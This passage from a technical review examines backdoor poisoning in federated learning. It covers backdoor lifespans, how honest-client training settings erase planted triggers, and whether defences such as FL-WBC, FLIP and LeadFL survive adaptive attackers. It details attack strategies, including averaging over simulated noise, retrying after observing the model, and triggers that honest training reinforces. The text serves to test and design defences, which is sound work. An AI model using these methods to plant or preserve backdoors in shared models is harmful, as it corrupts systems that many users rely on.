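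Even a perfect overlap would not guarantee that the defence works, because random noise does not restore a parameter to its old value. Neurotoxin did not exist when Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC in 2021. Dao and colleagues include Neurotoxin in their benchmark, BackFed, but report no results for FL-WBC, and Qin and colleagues ran Neurotoxin only against server defences. These studies therefore do not show whether FL-WBC works against Neurotoxin.

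### What a lifespan measures

Researchers usually measure durability as a lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which its success rate stays above 50%. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 more rounds after the attackers left, and the table gives some of the lifespans they found. The A3FL attack tunes its trigger to predicted changes in the model.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, A3FL | FEMNIST, fixed trigger | FEMNIST, A3FL |
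|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 263 | 299 | 48 | 40 |
| Median | 6 | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 292 | 49 | 64 |
| Krum | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A backdoor that succeeds often during the attack does not necessarily last. On CIFAR-10, the fixed trigger worked more often under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging, but it disappeared after 20 rounds under the trimmed mean and survived for 263 under plain averaging. A defence that measures only success during the attack would miss how long the backdoor lasts.

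The figure of 299 rounds is a ceiling, because the experiment ended there. The 50% threshold can also understate an attack's durability. A trigger divided among the malicious clients peaked at 46.1% success under plain averaging, so it received a lifespan of zero, even if it stayed near that level for hundreds of rounds. More seriously, the threshold can overstate durability. The IBA attack's optimised trigger lasted 299 rounds on CIFAR-10 under nearly every server rule, but it had fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Its success rate could therefore stay above 50% indefinitely, even with no poison in the parameters. A fairer measure would subtract the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

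Neurotoxin and Chameleon also lasted longer in BackFed's tests when all the malicious clients used the same data. Dao and colleagues explain that when these clients use different data, their updates point in different directions and spread over more parameters, including ones that honest clients use and will soon overwrite. The original tests of both attacks used shared data. BackFed's audit of published code found errors in Neurotoxin and A3FL, as well as a mistake in a third attack, 3DFed, that made one of the defences tested against it much worse at detecting malicious updates.

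Durability also depends on the server's learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the shared model towards the clients' average. At a low rate of 0.1, a fixed trigger took longer to take effect and longer to fade. The recurrence explains both, because a lower rate shrinks $a$ and $r$ by the same factor. The final level $a/r$ stays the same, but the model approaches it and recovers from it more slowly. If honest training removes 10% of the effect per round at full rate, the effect halves in about seven rounds. At a tenth of that rate, halving takes about 69 rounds.

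Some backdoors hardly faded. In BackFed's language tests, attackers controlling 10% of the clients scaled up their updates for 200 rounds. Success rates were above 95% and stayed there for the next 200 rounds. Zhang and colleagues had found that an ordinary backdoor in the same kind of next-word model vanished within 24 rounds, so a backdoor's lifespan reflects the strength of the attack and the training settings as much as the type of backdoor.

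### Ordinary training as the baseline

The honest clients' settings can distort a test of durability just as much. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), Lachnit and Karame found that the published evaluation of A3FL sharply reduced the honest clients' learning rate, to 0.002, when the attack began. When they repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.02, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%, although main-task accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

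An effect of this size is expected. In a direction with curvature 1, a round of 19 steps removes 32% of the damage at a learning rate of 0.02 but less than 4% at 0.002. If an attacker added damage $a$ in every round, the accumulated damage would settle at about $3a$ at the higher rate and $27a$ at the lower one.

In the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame examined, the settings of the malicious clients varied widely, but honest clients usually made two passes through their data, with little explanation for that choice. A3FL's evaluation is an extreme example of this practice. Lachnit and Karame then varied the honest clients' settings one at a time on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage by which each change shortened the longest lifespan the attacker could achieve. DarkFed is an attack for malicious clients that have no data for the task.

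| Change to honest training | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 87 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 47 | 73 | 63 | 85 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 96 | 70 | 100 | 62 |

Making 20 passes through the data instead of two shortened every lifespan by over 91%, and reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 shortened every one by over 70%. The high momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous ones, also lowered accuracy by up to 24.8 percentage points. Weight decay lowered it by at most 2.4 points, except against the full-combination attack, where the drop reached 6.2 points.

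Weight decay deserves special attention because it does directly what FL-WBC tries to do with noise. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which is equivalent to adding a small curvature $\lambda$ in every direction. The factor in the propagation formula becomes

$$\mathbf{I} - \eta\,(H + \lambda \mathbf{I}),$$

so even damage in the kernel of $H$ shrinks by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step. The effect is slow. At a learning rate of 0.1 and 16 steps per round, damage in a flat direction halves in about 430 rounds with $\lambda = 0.001$, and in about 4,300 with $\lambda = 0.0001$. Momentum shortens both times. Lachnit and Karame themselves attribute the benefit to weight decay's general restraint on large parameter values, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

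The recommended settings are a learning rate of 0.15 that falls slightly each round, ten passes through the data and batches of 32, with the usual momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. With plain averaging on the server, these settings cut Chameleon's average success after the attack from 40.1% to 10.3%, about chance for ten classes, and reduced its lifespan from 312 rounds to zero. The attackers in these runs had adjusted their own settings in response.

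A3FL shows the difference between a durable and a repeated attack most clearly, in tests where the server used FoolsGold, which gives less weight to updates that resemble one another. The recommended settings reduced A3FL's lifespan from 994 rounds to eight and its average success after the attack from 65.0% to 19.9%. But during the attack, the trigger still worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% under the original settings. Better training therefore made the model forget quickly but did not protect it while the attack continued. A regression over all the runs supports this distinction. Weight decay and batch size had a clear effect only after the attack, although the learning rate and the number of passes also mattered during it. Together, these settings explained less than a fifth of the variation.

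The recommended settings more than triple the computation on the devices, although Lachnit and Karame argue that the settings add little or none because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. Each client makes ten passes per round instead of two, so the total is 1,640 passes instead of 494. The smaller number of rounds may still save communication. Without an attack, accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points when the server used plain averaging, FoolsGold or Multi-Krum. The study covers only image classification.

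The 2021 tests of FL-WBC do not show that it can beat this baseline. The honest clients in those tests used a learning rate of 0.01 and made one pass over their data per round, which leaves much of the damage in place even in moderately curved directions. A higher learning rate or more passes might have repaired some of the same damage without added noise.

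## Do the defences hold against attackers who know them?

Anyone can read how FL-WBC works, because Sun and colleagues published its code. An adaptive attacker would study it and design the attack around it. Sun and colleagues argue that this would not help, for three reasons:

- What FL-WBC does on a client depends on that client's data, which the attacker cannot see.
- The attacker cannot predict which honest clients the server will select for the next round.
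- Even an attacker who knew the data and the selection could not predict the random noise.

Sun and colleagues conclude that "no effective attack can be adapted". Their main experiments do not test this conclusion, because the malicious clients attack the same way whether or not the honest clients use FL-WBC. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues strengthen the attack by pushing the damage towards the Hessian's kernel, but the honest clients in that experiment train without the defence.

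### The standard for adaptive tests

Sun and colleagues cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, which set the usual standard for such tests. It deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 of the published defences they examined, although the designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

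By this standard, besides listing what an attacker does not know, the designers have to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, build the best attack they can against the complete defence, and report the result.

If a defence is randomised, an attack tuned to one random draw may fail on the next. Attackers therefore simulate the defence many times and look for an attack that works on average, so they do not need to guess which numbers the defender will draw. Averaging 100 simulated draws reduces the random error to a tenth of that from a single draw.

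Federated learning favours the defender in one respect. A malicious client never sees the honest clients train, so it has to estimate what they do, whereas someone who attacks a finished model can often inspect all of it.

### Estimating the honest clients' training

The threat model in the FL-WBC paper makes this estimate fairly easy. The attacker's falsely labelled images come from the same distribution as the honest data, and malicious clients know as much as any other participant. With IID Fashion-MNIST data, five malicious clients hold about 3,000 ordinary images between them. These clients can run FL-WBC on those images and record which parameters usually receive noise. They can also compare successive versions of the shared model to see how honest training changes it.

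Secrecy gives more protection when the data are non-IID. If each malicious client received two blocks of images, like every other client, five of them together would have images from an average of only 6.6 of the ten classes. Their simulation would then be inaccurate for parameters that matter mainly for the missing classes.

However, the argument from secret data conflicts with the argument from random noise. Sun and colleagues write that the random numbers mainly determine what the defence does. If so, the clients' data have little influence on it, and keeping them secret hides little about the defence from an attacker. At a noise level of 0.4, about 80% of parameters receive noise at each step, by the rough estimate given earlier, so an attacker could assume that nearly all of them do.

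The DOPA attack described earlier shows that even a single malicious client can succeed by simulating honest training, although the data were only mildly non-IID and a weakness in the clean model helped the attack.

### Aiming at the average client

An attacker who cannot predict the server's selection can plan for the average client. Let $A^k$ be the product of the factors $\mathbf{I} - \eta H$ over client $k$'s local steps, so that $A^k\delta$ is the damage left in that client's copy after a round. If all clients have equal weight and train honestly, and the server selects them at random, the expected damage in the shared model is

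$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta_t] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A^k\,\hat\delta_{t-1}.$$

The selected set $S_t$ no longer appears in the formula. The actual result varies around this average, but usually not by much. Suppose clients retain 90% of the damage in some direction on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points between clients. If ten of the 100 clients are chosen at random, the share left in the shared model has a standard deviation of about three points. Over many rounds, much of the remaining variation also averages out.

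Unpredictable client selection helps the defender most when each round involves few clients and their data differ greatly. It gives no protection in the cross-silo setting, where every organisation takes part in every round.

### Noise with an average of zero

FL-WBC's noise is as likely to raise a parameter as to lower it by the same amount. Given everything that has happened before the step,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Upsilon \odot M] = 0.$$

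A noisy step therefore equals the ordinary gradient step on average. An attacker who ignores the noise still predicts the average step correctly, and only needs an attack strong enough to survive the variation around it.

Suppose the network scores the planted label higher than any other by a lead $\ell$. Each round of noise changes this lead by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If the changes are independent and roughly normal, and nothing else affects the lead, the probability that the planted label is still ahead after $n$ rounds is

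$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\tau\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs a lead of $1.64\tau$ for one round, $3.7\tau$ for five and $5.2\tau$ for ten.

An attacker on FL-WBC can guess that the noise is zero and still succeed if the model favours the planted answer by a large enough margin. Unpredictable noise therefore doesn't protect a model the way an unpredictable cryptographic key protects a message, because an almost correct guess at a key is as useless as any other wrong guess.

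This calculation leaves out honest training, which may remove the planted answer once the noise has moved the model. The noise can also lower the lead on average, because the network's scores do not change in proportion to its parameters. Both effects could make FL-WBC stronger than the formula suggests. But an attacker can simulate both, so they do not rule out adaptation.

### Watching the model and trying again

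All three reasons concern what the attacker can predict, but malicious clients can also observe the attack's result, because they receive the current shared model whenever the server selects them. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random and five of the 100 are malicious, at least one malicious client sees the model in about 42% of rounds. That client can check whether the model still gives the false label and attack more strongly if it does not. It can do this without knowing the honest clients' data, the next selection or the noise.

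Randomness in a defence also helps attackers who try repeatedly. If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of surviving FL-WBC for a useful length of time, and attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 50 would survive is 99.5%. The 2021 runs on Fashion-MNIST each contained about 50 attacks. The attacker may not need to adapt, as attack success rose again in the SPFL experiments when ordinary attackers returned.

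Secrecy and noise still hinder the attacker, who has to run many simulations, may lack data for some classes, and must make the model favour the planted answer by a wider margin. That may require larger updates, which a server can limit. Fresh noise also has an advantage over a fixed secret, because an attacker who learns one round's draws still can't predict the next round's. FL-WBC may well make an attack harder, but we can't tell how much harder from the argument by Sun and colleagues.

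### FLIP's test with attackers who copy the defence

The *FLIP* paper includes an adaptive test. FLIP's honest clients search the shared model for likely triggers and train against them. In the test, malicious clients run the same search and add the triggers they find to the images they use for backdoor training. The set-up is otherwise the same as in the earlier test of continuous attacks. The table compares this adaptive attack with the ordinary one, in per cent.

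| Dataset | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.9 | 0.6 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.7 | 18.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 14.0 | 71.3 | 60.1 |

The *FLIP* paper concludes that the defence still works, and its figures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST support this. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor became less effective, but main-task accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than under the ordinary attack, and almost 18 points lower than that of an undefended model under the ordinary attack. The attacker would therefore have failed to plant a hidden backdoor, but would have partly succeeded if the aim was to make the model useless.

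FLIP's confidence threshold may explain part of both changes on CIFAR-10. If the adaptive attack made the model less certain about every image, the threshold would discard more triggered images and more clean ones. The paper does not give results for the adaptive attack without the threshold, so this is a guess.

The test of FLIP is also weak by the standard of Tramèr and colleagues. A good adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack. On two of the three datasets, the adaptive attack had a lower success rate than the ordinary one.

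The attackers also did not target the confidence threshold, on which much of FLIP's protection depends. An attacker who knew the threshold would try to make the model confident about triggered images. The operator could respond by raising the threshold, but this can lower accuracy. In an ordinary continuous attack on MNIST, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced attack success from 1.9% to 0.9% and accuracy from 96.6% to 88.9%.

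An informed attacker could also choose a trigger that FLIP's search is unlikely to find, such as a reflection. Using a larger patch does not seem to be enough on its own, since FLIP kept attack success below 1% in MNIST tests with patches up to eight times the original size.

### Triggers that honest training reinforces

Some attackers do well without knowing the defence. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) studied personalised federated learning, in which each client adapts the shared model to its own data. This honest training tends to erase ordinary backdoors. Their attack, PFedBA, tunes the trigger so that the backdoor task and the main task change the parameters in similar ways. Honest clients training on clean images then tend to reinforce the backdoor instead of overwriting it.

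The attacker controlled ten of 100 clients and knew nothing about the honest clients, the server or any defences. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over clients' personal models. In the first three result columns, clients fine-tune the shared model on their own data. In the last three, they use Ditto, which Khan and colleagues list among the few defences that act during local training. N-BaIoT is a dataset of network traffic from household devices.

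| Dataset | Fine-tuning, no attack | Fine-tuning, Neurotoxin | Fine-tuning, PFedBA | Ditto, no attack | Ditto, Neurotoxin | Ditto, PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.4 | 48.2 | 97.4 | 10.5 | 38.3 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 47.3 | 98.7 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.1 | 79.2 | 100 | 1.2 | 84.9 | 100 |
| N-BaIoT | 5.2 | 93.0 | 100 | 5.2 | 92.3 | 100 |

PFedBA lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of these eight cases. Ditto gave no useful protection here, though it may limit other kinds of poisoning.

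Lyu and colleagues also had clients run Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, two methods for removing backdoors from a trained model. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger, then trains the model to ignore it or prunes neurons associated with it. They report that PFedBA defeated both methods, along with four server defences. This was not strictly an adaptive test, because the attacker did not know which defence the clients used. That makes the result more worrying, since knowing the defence could only help the attacker.

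PFedBA may pose the same problem for FL-WBC as Chameleon does. A backdoor that shares parameters with the main task would receive less of the noise, and honest training might repair any damage the noise did. This alone doesn't show that FL-WBC would fail, but PFedBA would be a sensible attack to test against it.

Before changing any parameters, the attacker also tunes the trigger to fool the current model. As with DOPA, part of the attack's success may therefore come from a weakness that a clean model also has. Lyu and colleagues do not say whether they used the tuned trigger for the figures without an attack. If they did not, those figures would understate how well it works on a clean model.

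A3FL, an attack from 2023, is adaptive in a similar sense. The attacker tunes the trigger to how the shared model may change, including when training makes it forget the trigger, rather than to a particular defence. The attacker uses only the shared model and the malicious clients' data. Dao and colleagues report results for A3FL only against server defences. The tests by Lachnit and Karame are among the few in which attackers could respond to a change on the client side. In those tests, the backdoor worked during the attack but faded quickly afterwards.

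### Attacks chosen to fit the defence

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tests the F3BA attack against seven defences. F3BA changes a small share of the weights that matter least to the main task, and tunes the trigger to fit them. The attacker can choose those weights in two ways, depending on the defence's weakness. The attacker controls four of 20 clients and cannot see or alter the honest clients' updates.

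Three of the defences use robust aggregation, one is the certified defence CRFL, and three try to remove backdoors from the shared model. Two of those three use distillation on the server. In the third, FedMV Pruning, each client ranks the filters in the network's last convolutional layer by how active they are on its own data, and the server combines the rankings to decide which filters to remove.

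F3BA got past all three removal defences on CIFAR-10. So did Neurotoxin and an attack that divides the trigger among malicious clients, although neither was designed for these defences. The defences were therefore weak, and the result doesn't show that F3BA needed knowledge of them to succeed. An adaptive attacker could also exploit FedMV Pruning by having malicious clients submit false rankings.

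CRFL did better, since enough of its noise stopped F3BA, but only with the huge loss of accuracy mentioned earlier.

### An attacker who sees every honest update

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much more powerful attacker, who knows the server's rule and all its settings and sees every honest update before sending any malicious ones. Real attackers would rarely know so much, but the paper assumes this because a defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against weaker ones. A defence that fails may still be useful in practice.

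Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks for 13 defences and ran them on seven, all of which act on the server. The main tests used 20 clients and CIFAR-10, with up to eight malicious clients. They also combined several defences with fine-tuning, in which the server trains the shared model further on a small clean dataset. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence, with the attack success rate in brackets. Two malicious clients were also enough to break the seventh defence, a variant of the median of means, with success rates of 99.8% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

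| Server defence | Alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | more than 8 (26.9%) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | more than 8 (13.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9%) | more than 8 (35.5%) |
| Limit on update length | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) |
| Median of means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (84.7%) |
| Fine-tuning | 1 (87.5%) | – |

FLAME is the most relevant defence here, because it adds random noise to the shared model after filtering updates by direction and limiting their length. The attacker trained the backdoor to withstand noise it could not predict. The backdoor succeeded just over half the time with two malicious clients and 98.3% of the time with eight. FL-WBC might do better, because it adds its noise during honest clients' training and in different places. But the FLAME result shows that unpredictable noise does not always prevent an effective adaptive attack.

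From the honest updates, this attacker could learn the effect of FL-WBC's noise in the current round and try to compensate for it immediately, but could not learn the noise in later rounds, when the defence has to remove the damage. The third argument by Sun and colleagues is therefore most relevant to a single attack and much less relevant to an attacker who returns every round.

Fenaux and colleagues explain their results by the distance between malicious and honest updates. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work best when the distance is large, while fine-tuning works best when the distance is small, because it can then remove the backdoor without much harm to the rest of the model. An attacker can choose a distance that works against a single defence, but two well-matched defences may leave no distance that works against both.

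This supports Sun and colleagues' view that a defence for the shared model should work alongside one on the server. It also shows that the choice of server defence matters, because fine-tuning made Krum much stronger but did not raise the number of clients needed to break the median of means. Like fine-tuning, honest clients' local training uses clean data. But the server fine-tunes the shared model after averaging, so malicious updates in the same round do not dilute the correction.

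Some caution is needed about the combined defences. Fenaux and colleagues use a success rate of 50% as their threshold, and a model defended by Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning still gave the attacker's label to more than a third of triggered images. They argue that the best attack on the server's filter must also be the best attack on the combination. That follows if only the distance matters, but two malicious updates at the same distance can point in different directions, and one may survive further training much better than the other. In their tests, Neurotoxin, which targets durable parameters, had success rates of only 3 to 4% against the three best combinations, but it was not designed to evade both parts of a combination.

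### What a fair test of FL-WBC and LeadFL would measure

None of the tests by Lyu and colleagues, by Fenaux and colleagues, or in the *FLIP* and F3BA papers included FL-WBC or LeadFL, so they give no direct evidence of how either defence would fare against an attacker who knows it.

A fair test of FL-WBC could examine the three reasons separately by giving the attacker one more secret at a time:

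| What the attacker knows | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| The algorithm, noise level and server's rule | The benefit of knowing the defence, compared with an ordinary attack |
| Also the honest clients' data | The protection from secret data |
| Also the server's future selections | The protection from unpredictable selection |
| Also the noise that clients will draw | The protection from random noise |

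If attack success hardly rose from one row to the next, the secret revealed between them would not be what protects the model. At each level, the testers should try several attacks, including ordinary ones, ones that average over simulated noise, and ones that share parameters with the main task, and report the most effective. The numbers of malicious clients and attacks should stay the same across levels, since otherwise the effect of a larger attack could be mistaken for better adaptation to the defence.

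The honest clients should use FL-WBC at several noise levels, with and without robust aggregation, on IID and non-IID data. For each setting, the testers should report main-task accuracy, attack success during the attack and in each later round, and the trigger's success on a clean model. Tracking the size of $\delta$ would show whether the defence removes the damage or only disrupts the planted answer. The comparison should also include honest training with well-tuned settings and no added noise.

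Because FL-WBC is random, one or two runs would not be enough to test it. Even if an attack failed in all 20 runs of an experiment, its true chance of success could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, which would be high enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Testing LeadFL, by Zhu and colleagues, requires a different attack because its penalty pushes the curvature of the honest clients' loss in a known direction, so an attacker can predict its effect better than that of random noise. The obvious target is wherever the penalty fails to create curvature, for example in parameters that the honest clients' data barely affect. The attacker could estimate where these are by running LeadFL on the malicious clients' data. A test should measure how much curvature the penalty adds along the attacker's chosen direction, and whether the damage there shrinks over the following rounds.
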